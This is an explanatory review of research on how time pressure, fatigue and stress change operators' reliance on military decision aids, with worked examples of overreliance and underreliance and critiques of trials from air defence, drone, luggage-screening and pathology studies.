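# Reproducing stress, fatigue and time pressure in trials of military decision aids

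## What is reliance on a decision aid, and why would stress change it?

A decision aid is software that offers a diagnosis, recommendation or plan, which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use such aids to rank targets, plan routes and compare courses of action. In air defence, for example, an operator watches a display on which each aircraft appears as a moving symbol. The aid compares the aircraft's speed, height, course and identification signal with stored patterns and labels the symbol "friend" or "foe". Before acting on the label, the operator can check the same data, ask another unit or hail the aircraft by radio. The operator and the aid form a human-machine team, and a commander cares about how many friendly aircraft the team spares and how many hostile ones it stops.

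Such teams have killed people on their own side. During the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that the operators went along with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

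Suppose an army tests its labelling aid in a quiet room, with operators who slept well and may take as long as they like over each aircraft. The trial will show how people use the aid when they have the time and energy to check it. In service, the same operators might have forty seconds, four hours of sleep and good reason to think the aircraft is coming to attack them. Even if the software performs just as it did in the trial, the operators may rely on it more or less than they did, and it isn't obvious which. They could accept labels without checking them, or they could stop trusting anything they haven't seen for themselves.

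Section 139 of Title 10 of the United States Code defines operational test and evaluation as the field test of weapons, equipment or munitions "under realistic combat conditions", and the evaluation of the results. The test is meant to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the section as it stood in April 2026. Congress amended other parts of the section in 2025 but did not change the definition. The definition also covers any key component of a weapon, which would seem to include a labelling aid inside a missile battery. It does not mention deadlines, lost sleep or fear, so testers have to decide how much of each is needed for realistic conditions.

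### Stressors, stress and fatigue

In everyday speech, people use "stress" for both the pressure on a person and the person's response, but researchers running trials need a separate word for each. A stressor is a condition imposed on the operator, such as a deadline, a night without sleep or a threat. Stress is the operator's bodily and mental response to it.

The same stressor can leave one operator calm and another shaken. Flood and Keegan (2022), in *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, explain this with the transactional theory of the psychologist Richard Lazarus and colleagues. In that theory, a person judges what is at stake in a situation and whether he or she has the means to cope, and a stressor produces stress only in someone who perceives it as stressful. A veteran may see a one-minute deadline as a challenge, while a recruit sees it as a threat.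 If an experimenter sets the deadline and assumes that everyone felt pressed, a null result can mean either that stress has no effect on reliance or that nobody was stressed.

A manipulation check guards against this by measuring whether the stressor produced the intended state, for example with a rating scale or a heart-rate recording. The studies of harsh military training courses that Flood and Keegan reviewed recorded changes in memory, attention and reaction time, but did not directly measure how stressed the trainees felt. It therefore remains largely unclear how much of the change came from psychological stress and how much from hunger, cold or exhaustion.

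Fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to keep up effort, and it can come from lost sleep, the hour of the night or long work. In *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, Borghetti, Curley and colleagues (2024) define mental fatigue more narrowly, as a feeling of tiredness and aversion, often with some cognitive decline, during or after long mental activity. Aversion matters because a tired operator may still be able to cross-check a label but not want to. A trial that measures only capacity, say with a reaction-time test, will miss that.

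Time pressure means having less time than the operator would need to decide with normal care. It is easy to confuse with workload, which is the amount the operator has to do at once. An operator with fifteen seconds to classify the only aircraft on the screen is under time pressure but has a light workload. With thirty aircraft, two radio channels and no particular deadline, the workload is heavy, yet each decision can wait. The two tend to occur together. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review for NASA, describes emergencies in which pilots must choose a course of action under high workload, time pressure and ambiguous indications. The literature also uses the terms loosely. Staal's *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (2004), for example, lists both workload and fatigue among its "putative stressors". Trials are worth designing to separate time pressure from workload,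 because a designer who shortens the deadline and adds aircraft at the same time can't tell which change affected the operators' behaviour.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is acting on the aid's advice. It must be judged from operators' behaviour rather than their stated trust, since an operator can praise the aid in a questionnaire and still check every label it gives.

Each label is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. Accepting a wrong label is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. The two basic measurements are therefore how often the operator accepts right labels and how often the operator accepts wrong ones. People who worry about automation tend to overlook underreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues point to a body of research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes then override it even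 where it plainly outperforms them.

Human-factors researchers call it a commission error when an operator takes a wrong action because an aid recommended it. To tell whether the aid caused the error, they need to compare operators with and without it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an early flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist, who received no automated advice. The automated checklist seems to account for about 50 of those 75 percentage points. The rest is ordinary human error, which researchers would have attributed to the aid if they had not tested an unaided group.

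Another way to isolate the influence of advice is to ask for an answer before giving any. In this design, the judge-advisor paradigm, the participant gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Where the answers are numbers, researchers often compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an operator first puts the chance that an aircraft is hostile at 40%, the aid puts it at 80%, and the operator settles on 70%. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75, meaning the operator moved three quarters of the way towards the aid's estimate. A value of 0 means the operator's estimate did not change, and 1 means the operator adopted the aid's estimate. The formula is undefined when the operator's first estimate equals the aid's. It also does not measure whether the advice was good, so a high weight may reflect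 a good or a bad decision.

This design has a drawback in trials of pressure, because operators who must commit to an answer before seeing the label have to do some independent thinking that they might have skipped when hurried. Giving the initial answer also uses some of the time allowed. Showing the label from the start is closer to how most aids work, but then researchers don't know what the operator would have decided alone.

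The share of final decisions that match the aid is the simplest measure of reliance, but a poor one, because it includes every case in which the operator would have reached the same answer anyway. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran a judge-advisor experiment with 348 online participants in Japan, who made 50 yes-or-no predictions with advice from one, three or five AI models. When the task was to predict whether defendants would reoffend, agreement with the advice was 80% with one adviser and 85% with five, a statistically significant difference. Yet participants with five advisers were not significantly more likely to change their answers to match the advice. When they began with the right answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 73% of the time, the same rate as participants with one adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that reliance had not risen.

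Agreement can even fall while overreliance grows, as the friend-or-foe aid shows.

### The friend-or-foe aid in numbers

In this invented example, the aid labels 1,000 aircraft, 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. There are only two labels, so an operator who rejects the aid's label corrects an error if the label was wrong and introduces one if it was right.

With time to check, the operators reject 70% of the aid's errors and 5% of its correct labels. They catch 70 of the 100 errors and wrongly reject 45 of the 900 correct labels, so the team is right on 925 aircraft, or 92.5%. Under a deadline, they reject 30% of the errors and 15% of the correct labels. They catch 30 errors and wrongly reject 135 correct labels, so the team is right on 79.5% of the aircraft, compared with 90% if they had accepted every label.

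| Operators | Errors rejected | Correct labels rejected | Agreement with the aid | Team correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With time | 70% | 5% | 88.5% | 92.5% |
| Under a deadline | 30% | 15% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Accepting everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Under the deadline, the operators accepted 70% of the aid's errors, up from 30%, and rejected good advice three times as often. Overreliance and underreliance therefore rose together. Agreement still fell by five points because correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the extra rejections of good advice outnumbered the extra acceptances of bad advice. A reader who saw only the agreement figures would wrongly conclude that pressure had made the operators more independent of the aid.

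The hurried operators would also have done better, on average, by deferring completely. Overriding the aid pays only if the operators are sufficiently choosy about it. If the aid is right with probability p, overrides raise the team's accuracy above the aid's own when

(share of errors rejected) / (share of correct labels rejected) > p / (1 − p)

For an aid that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. The operators with time reach 14, and the operators under the deadline reach 2. More reliance under pressure can therefore raise average accuracy, from 79.5% to 90% in this example, but it also lets all of the aid's errors through.

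Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Average accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but accepting a wrong label may mean firing a missile at a friendly aircraft, while rejecting a correct one may mean only a delay and a radio call. Suppose that accepting a wrong label is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The total harm is then 70k + 135 for the hurried operators and 100k for full acceptance, so the hurried operators do better when k is above 4.5, despite their lower accuracy. Rejecting a correct label could just as easily be the worse mistake, for instance if the aid's typical error is to call a friend hostile when the crew has no intention of firing yet, and its correct labels include incoming missiles. If a trial reports the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong labels, readers can apply the value of k that fits their case, which they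 can't do with a single accuracy figure because it fixes k at 1.

### Telling wrong labels from right ones

Both rates can change for two different reasons. An operator may become worse at telling wrong labels from right ones, or may become more or less willing to reject labels in general. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these. For a decision aid, treat a wrong label as the signal and a rejection as its detection. Let H be the share of wrong labels that the operator rejects, and F the share of right labels that the operator rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

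sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means that the operator rejects right and wrong labels equally often and so cannot tell them apart. A higher c means that the operator is more inclined to accept labels, whether right or wrong.

For the operators with time, d′ is 2.17 and c is 0.56. Under the deadline, d′ drops to 0.51 and c rises slightly to 0.78. The deadline made operators slightly more inclined to accept labels, but its main effect was to greatly reduce their ability to spot a bad one.

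A different kind of pressure might leave d′ at 2.17 and only make people readier to accept labels. If it produced the same overreliance as before, with 30% of errors rejected, they would reject only about 0.35% of correct labels, and the team would score 92.7%, slightly better than the operators with plenty of time. In both cases 70% of errors get through, but the scores are 13 points apart. The remedy depends on which case it is. Training people to be more suspicious might help the second crew if accepted errors do serious harm, but it would help the first crew little, because they already reject plenty of labels and choose the wrong ones.

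Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment showed something close to a real shift in willingness to follow advice, though no stressor caused it. In a task about predicting people's incomes, 30 participants each had three AI advisers, which sometimes all agreed and sometimes split two to one. When the majority correctly contradicted a participant's first answer, participants switched to the majority's answer 46% of the time after a split and 90% of the time after a unanimous verdict. When the majority was wrong and the participant had been right, participants kept their own answer 60% of the time after a split and 21% of the time after a unanimous verdict. Unanimity therefore made them more likely to follow both good and bad advice. Some of that was sensible, because agreement among advisers is evidence that they are right.

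These statistics are less reliable in trials of good aids, because they depend on how each operator treats wrong advice, and a better aid gives less of it. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes only five errors in 50 labels, and z is infinite if an operator rejects all five or none.

Counting accepted errors also does not show what the operator did before accepting the advice. Verification means checking the aid's advice against independent information before acting, and a simulator can record it, for example by logging which data the operator opened. Automation bias is the tendency to let the advice replace one's own search for evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which the operator follows the aid without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator follows the aid despite having seen that evidence. Acceptance rates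 count an operator who never opened the flight data the same as one who read it and deferred to the aid anyway.

### Why pressure could push either way

People have long suspected that stress contributes to military accidents. The psychologist Christopher Wickens suggested that it may have played a part when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Needs and Opportunities for Human Factors Research* (1995). This leaves open whether stress would make a crew rely more or less on a decision aid. Three theories offer different answers, and sometimes the same theory predicts either result depending on the details of the task.

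Robert Hockey's compensatory control model (1997) starts from the observation that people under strain often keep doing their main job quite well. In the model, well-practised work normally takes little effort. When performance slips below the person's own standard, or the demands grow too high, control passes to a more effortful level. As Borghetti and colleagues describe it, the person can then either put in more effort, which protects the goal but causes strain and discomfort, or lower the goal and accept worse performance. Even when someone puts in more effort, problems tend to appear elsewhere. Flood and Keegan list neglected side tasks, mental short cuts, worse mood and poorer teamwork.

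Some evidence from soldiers supports this kind of protection. Flood and Keegan cite a study of a survival course that included a mock prisoner-of-war interrogation. Afterwards, simple reactions were slower, but performance on more complex tasks was unchanged or better. Other studies of similar courses found losses in memory, attention and reasoning, so the protection is not reliable.

How stress changes reliance depends on what the operator regards as the goal. If the goal is to avoid shooting down a friend, checking the label is part of the main task, and a strained operator will protect it and neglect the log-keeping, so checking might hold steady or even increase. If the goal is to have a label on every aircraft, the operator can meet it by pressing "accept". Flood and Keegan doubt that people in combat can lower their targets much, since others set those targets for them. A decision aid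 weakens that argument because it lets an operator take less care while still meeting every target that a superior can see.

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that arousal narrows attention, so that people use fewer of the cues around them. At first they drop irrelevant cues, which can improve performance, but as arousal rises further they drop cues they need. Whether this makes a frightened operator rely more on an aid's label depends on the screen. If the label is a flashing red symbol in the middle of the display and the flight data are in a side menu, the operator will miss the data and rely too much on the label. If the label is a line of text in the corner and the operator is staring at the track of an aircraft that has just turned towards the ship, the operator will miss the label. Attentional control theory, a later account that Flood and Keegan review, makes the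 related prediction that anxiety draws attention away from a person's current goal and towards whatever stands out. Two trials with the same stressor but different screen layouts could therefore correctly find opposite effects.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) gives the most direct theoretical support for the common worry about deference. It reviews experiments on complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system, and on automation bias, and explains both through attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and the operator neglects the automated one because it seems to be taking care of itself. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing the same review, add that bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the analysis, and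 that workload and time constraints also affect it. On this account, a heavier load should reduce checking and increase overreliance, most of all with an aid that has a good record.

Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading medical scans. Researchers also disagree about how much trust matters. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and bias as products of overtrust. Linda Skitka, Mosier and colleagues put more weight on saving effort, arguing that people accept the aid's answer because looking for evidence is work, whatever they believe about the machine. If overtrust is the cause, a deadline should do little harm to operators who have learned where the aid fails, but if saving effort is the cause, those operators may still not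 look for evidence.

Suppose an operator near the end of a long watch, at four in the morning, sees a single aircraft on the screen, labelled "foe". Parasuraman and Manzey's account gives little reason to expect extra complacency, because no other task competes for attention. Under Hockey's model, the operator could either make an extra effort to check the label or accept a lower standard of checking. Narrowed attention is unlikely to be a problem in someone so drowsy. With nine more aircraft and a thirty-second limit, Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts less checking, while the effect of narrowed attention depends on where the label sits on the display. Fatigue, workload and time pressure therefore probably don't all change reliance in the same direction, and a trial that combines them as "stress" is unlikely to show whether they do.

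Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error is not automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check. They apply this to Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets in the Gaza war, whose outputs analysts reportedly approved after only a few seconds in some cases. If those analysts lacked the time to verify a target, they argue, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than from a bias in the analysts. Similarly, operators in a simulator who get ten seconds for a check that takes thirty will accept or reject labels more or less blindly, and their acceptance rates will mostly reflect the experimenter's deadline.

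## How do trials impose time pressure, and does it increase reliance?

How much pressure a deadline creates depends on how long operators would take to do the task without one, which published experiments often don't report. Experimenters also differ in how they treat unfinished decisions and when the aid gives its advice, and either choice can make reliance appear to rise or fall.

### Fixed limits and unfinished decisions

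Trials most commonly impose time pressure by allowing the same number of seconds for every decision. A fixed limit is easy to copy in another laboratory, but some operators will still be deciding when it expires, so the experimenter needs a rule for scoring unfinished decisions.

The measured effect of a deadline on reliance can depend on how a trial scores unfinished decisions. Suppose a friend-or-foe aid mislabels ten aircraft. Without a deadline, an operator accepts three of the wrong labels and catches seven. With a deadline, the operator immediately accepts the same three, catches two, and is still checking the other five when time runs out. If the experimenter discards the unfinished decisions, the operator accepted three of five wrong labels, or 60%. If the system acts on its own label unless somebody objects, the operator in effect accepted eight of ten. If the system does nothing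 until somebody confirms, the operator accepted three of ten, the same as without a deadline. The best scoring rule is probably the one the real system follows, but readers need the number of time-outs whichever rule is used.

Trials differ in how they treat late answers. In a drone-strike experiment at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, moved on to the next trial if the participant had not answered in time. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, told participants that a late answer would count as "no threat in this bag". Their aid made nine mistakes in every 60 bags, eight of them false alarms. When the aid flagged a bag and the participant ran out of time, the participant was scored as having overruled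 it, correctly if the alarm was false and wrongly if the bag held a gun or knife. Slow participants could therefore appear less reliant on the aid than they were.

Trials can also limit how long participants see the evidence instead of how long they have to answer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, and participants answered after the faces had disappeared. This tests what people do when they have seen too little, rather than when they must answer quickly. Someone who saw two faces for only two seconds has good reason to rely on an aid, however long they then have to think.

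### A faster flow of work

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a ten-second countdown to hurry pathologists, but they point out that time pressure in real clinics usually comes from the number of cases waiting. The two may affect people differently, because a pathologist with a pile of slides can save time on the easy ones and spend it on a hard one, which a countdown prevents. An air-defence operator with several aircraft on the screen can divide time in a similar way, at least until one of them gets close.

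Experimenters can imitate a backlog by sending tasks faster, but this raises workload along with time pressure. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) is a US Army study with this kind of design. In it, 17 Army aviators did four five-minute runs of a computer task that combined radio calls, system monitoring, target tracking and resource management. The aviators could hand any of these jobs to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance on a job dropped below a threshold. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high, with an average workload rating of 20.8 where they followed prompts and 15.9 where they didn't.

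This fits the idea that busy people accept help from a machine, but the experimenters did not assign those workload ratings. A struggling aviator will tend to report a high workload, and will also see more prompts and have more reason to follow them. The experimenters did control the order of easy and hard spells within a run. The order made no significant difference to how long the aviators left the automation on, but the contrast was weak because both orders mixed easy and hard spells. Lowering the automation's reliability from 90% to 70% made no significant difference either, and trust questionnaires did not predict who used the automation. Ranes and colleagues did not compare short deadlines with long ones, and they measured how long the automation was on, so their results don't show whether hurried aviators accept more bad advice.

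### A deadline moved mid-mission

In war, a change of plan often reduces the time available. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, reproduced this with a task based on planning Tomahawk missile strikes. They analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each participant had five minutes to match missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the software for a plan. The software's plans always obeyed the firm rules, such as the type of warhead a mission needed, but were usually not the best available. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities of the missions after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to plan again.

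The odds of participants asking the automation for a plan were about twice as high in the high-pressure version (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Overall performance did not differ significantly. Three recurring sequences of mouse actions made up about 85% of what participants did, and the frequency of each did not change significantly.

The new orders reduced the time available, but they also made the first plan obsolete and gave participants a second problem to solve. That second problem might well have led participants to ask for help again even without time pressure. Boussemart and colleagues checked that the two versions produced similar behaviour in the first three and a half minutes. This rules out a difference in the difficulty of the starting scenarios, but it does not separate the effect of the shorter time from that of the extra planning. They would have needed another condition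 to do that, in which the priorities reversed but participants had unlimited time to respond.

In interviews afterwards, several participants said they had felt too pressed to think clearly after the orders changed, and realised too late that they should have used the automation. Some had refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand, and the researchers had the impression that the change of orders hurt these participants most. The best score under high pressure came from a participant who asked for the automated plan, considered it good enough and improved one pair of missiles. Pressure can therefore cause underreliance as well, if operators are too rushed to remember the aid or have never learned to use it.

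### Limits based on each operator's own pace

Giving every operator the same time limit puts more pressure on slow operators than on quick ones. To avoid this, an experimenter can first time the operators without a deadline, then give each a fixed fraction of their own median time. At 60%, an operator who normally takes 6 seconds gets 3.6 seconds, and one who normally takes 12 gets 7.2. Under a common limit of 8 seconds, the first operator would feel no pressure and the second would feel a good deal, so the average would mix results from pressured and unpressured operators.

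Personal time limits also have drawbacks. Operators get faster with practice, so a limit that was tight at first may become comfortable later in the day. Operators who guess that the first session sets their limit can work slowly to get a longer one. In combat, the time available to respond to an incoming missile doesn't depend on the operator's usual speed. Personal limits therefore suit trials of how time pressure affects reliance in general, but a trial of whether a crew can use a particular aid in a particular battle needs the deadline that battle would set.

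An easier method is to set one limit based on how long a group typically takes when unhurried. Boussemart and colleagues chose five minutes because people in pilot studies found it comfortable. Hua and colleagues used limits of ten, five and two seconds. They cite earlier face-matching studies in which people without a limit took five or six seconds on average. By that standard, the ten-second limit was generous, the five-second limit was close to normal and the two-second limit was severe.

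### When the advice appears

Time pressure can raise or lower reliance on an aid, depending on whether participants see its advice before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were worse at moving away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, participants made their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and those with less time were less willing to change it. In both experiments, participants with less time seem to have stuck with whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own.

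In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) used a simulated luggage-screening task to test advice given before or after the participant inspected an X-ray image. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for the inspection, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. When the advice came first, the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid, but when it came after the inspection, the shorter limit hurt only those working alone. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

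Later authors disagree about what this work shows about reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as a case of people relying less on automation under time pressure, while Salatino and colleagues cite it to support the view that pressure may increase overreliance. Performance alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because overreliance and underreliance both lower a team's accuracy.

### Compliance in the early studies

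The clearest evidence that time pressure increases reliance on automated aids comes from target-detection experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with an aid that gave its own diagnosis. Both the time available and the aid's reliability varied. Participants depended more on the aid under time pressure, which improved the human-aid team's performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when reliability was low.

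*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) summarises a related study by Rice and Keller that found much the same. With enough time, operators tended to ignore the advice of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they complied, and did as well as the aid or better. Complying helps because overriding an aid that is right 95% of the time improves accuracy only if the operator rejects wrong advice at more than 19 times the rate at which they reject right advice. Few people can do that when the target is hard to see, so a deadline that stops them trying will raise their score. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. The benefit of complying under pressure was smaller for easy targets, which operators are better at finding on their own.

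People who comply with an aid under time pressure can keep complying after the pressure is removed. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University used a 95% reliable aid in two sessions, with time pressure in both, neither, only the first or only the second. Students hurried in the first session did just as well in the second whether or not they were hurried again, because they kept complying even when they had time to overrule the aid.

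This habit is good when the aid stays 95% reliable, but it would be dangerous if the aid got worse between sessions. It also complicates the many experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure. Participants who start with the short time limit may keep complying with the aid under the long one, which makes the two conditions look more alike than they are. Reversing the order for half the participants does not remove this effect, so a null result from such a design is weaker evidence than it seems unless the researchers also compare the first sessions alone.

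### Checking and catching errors

If hurried people comply more, they might be checking less. The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues measured checking directly. Participants saw the whole X-ray image for a fifth of a second, then could view it only through a small window that they moved with the mouse and that covered about 6% of the image. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. Both groups worked half the time with an aid that was 85% accurate. The researchers analysed data from 45 participants, all novices.

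The hurried group detected threats less well and, when the bag held no threat, uncovered less of the image before deciding. Hurried people will search less even without an aid, so this drop in verification alone doesn't show automation bias. To show that, a trial must find that the deadline reduces searching more with advice than without it. The aid lowered performance overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its only moderate reliability.

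*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) used a task closer to military work. Participants chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on each mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice, and had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload. Salatino and colleagues, summarising the study, add that participants caught fewer of the aid's errors.

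Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about the aid's reasoning. More transparency made people use the advice more accurately and trust it more, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit. Operators need time to take in an explanation, so a designer who adds explanations to an aid because they worked well with unhurried operators shouldn't expect them to cancel out the effect of a deadline.

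Hua and colleagues used the judge-advisor design. Their 129 online participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from a simulated facial-recognition system. Participants knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy at every viewing time, most when they saw the faces for only two seconds, but wrong advice made them less accurate at every viewing time. On average, participants with advice still did worse than the system alone.

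The rise in reliance here was largely sensible, because people with a poor view of the faces had more to gain from the advice. There is less evidence on overreliance, because the system made only two errors in each set of 26 pairs. In an earlier version with an easier set of faces, Hua and colleagues found results in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. They suspect that participants were already so accurate on their own that the advice could help them only a little.

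### Military cadets and officers

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make soldiers follow an AI's advice more. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the "moral" scenarios, attacking offered a military advantage but would probably harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds per decision, with or without AI advice, which arrived after they had reviewed the scenario. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

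Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified scenarios, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the moral ones. Salatino and colleagues report a significant effect on attacks only for scenario type. Their degrees of freedom imply that this analysis included only about 28 of the 36 participants. The researchers don't explain why, but one possibility is that some participants failed to answer within the short time limit.

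Average responsibility ratings did fall, from 75.2 without AI advice to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with a 15-second limit to 70.8 with a 4-second limit. The effect of the shorter limit was clearest in the moral scenarios, where ratings fell from 73.8 to 70.3. These changes are small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible for what they did. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of the time limit as support for the idea that pressure may lead to overreliance, but their data don't establish this. A person can feel less responsible for a hurried decision simply because it was hurried. The experiment measured how often participants attacked, but the paper doesn't report how often they followed the AI, so it can't show whether they followed it too much.

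A later preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, comes closer to testing this because the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Military cadets and officers again decided whether to bomb a position, under high or low time pressure. AI advice made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Time pressure alone did not significantly change their moral decisions either. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but seemed to take back some of that responsibility when its advice was wrong.

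This is the most direct evidence against the assumption that hurried soldiers defer to machines, because the participants were military and the study measured whether they accepted bad advice. However, obviously wrong advice takes little time to spot, so even a short deadline may leave enough time to reject it. The result is therefore less reassuring about an aid whose mistakes look plausible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a larger sample, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, but did not test time pressure on its own. The cadets identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of their wings and tails. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. To make some rounds harder, Kahn and colleagues varied the time limit (10 or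 7 seconds) together with how much of the aircraft was hidden. They do not report the effect of time separately, and their main comparison uses only the easier rounds.

In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the two groups, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets can evidently resist bad advice under a time limit of several seconds, but the study cannot show whether they would resist it better if they had a minute.

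Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, but this figure may overstate underreliance because they counted any cadet who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. Their total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). If they did, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who had given the right answer before seeing the same answer from the AI.

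### A contrary result from pathology

Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure increased reliance among people who were experts at the task. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people estimated the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

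This was a modified weight of advice, which stays between 0 and 1:

weight = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The formula can register reliance where there was none. Suppose a pathologist estimates 40% in the first round and, two weeks later, would say 50% without any help. The AI's estimate is 60%, but the pathologist ignores it and answers 50%. The formula gives 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5, as if the pathologist had moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may come from this extra variation. In a regression analysis, the AI's coefficient also rose under the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, but this does not fully answer the objection, because the AI's figure and the pathologist's second look both carry information about the same cells.

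A simpler count showed no increase in reliance under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert's estimate was on the correct side of a medically important 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened 19 times in 280 decisions without the countdown and 19 times in 280 with it. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. At most, it suggests that time pressure made errors larger when experts followed wrong advice, but did not make them follow it more often.

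### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers have counted different things as reliance.

| Experiment | Comparison | Measure | With less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boussemart and colleagues | 5 minutes, or new orders with 90 seconds left | Requests for an automated plan | Rose |
| Tatasciore and Loft | 25 or 12 seconds | Accuracy in accepting and rejecting advice | Fell |
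| Hua and colleagues | 10, 5 or 2 seconds' viewing | Improvement after seeing advice | Rose |
| *Split-Second Decisions* | Low or high pressure | Acceptance of obviously wrong advice | No significant change |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or 10 seconds | Weight of advice | Rose |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No limit or 10 seconds | Correct answers overturned by wrong advice | No change |

The measures that rose under time pressure were mostly of how much people used the aid, whether or not it was right, while those that stayed flat were of how often people gave in to its errors. Both can occur in the same people, as happened with the pathologists. The main exception is Tatasciore and Loft's study, in which hurried participants became worse at telling good advice from bad.

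An aid's reliability matters relative to the operator's own. Suppose an operator is right 85% of the time at leisure and 65% in a hurry, while the aid is right 92% of the time either way. The operator then has far more reason to accept the aid's advice when hurried. Rice and colleagues' participants gained from accepting advice under time pressure when the aid was good and lost when it was poor. The aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study did not distinguish between 90% and 70% reliability, so operators under load may not adjust to an aid's quality by themselves.

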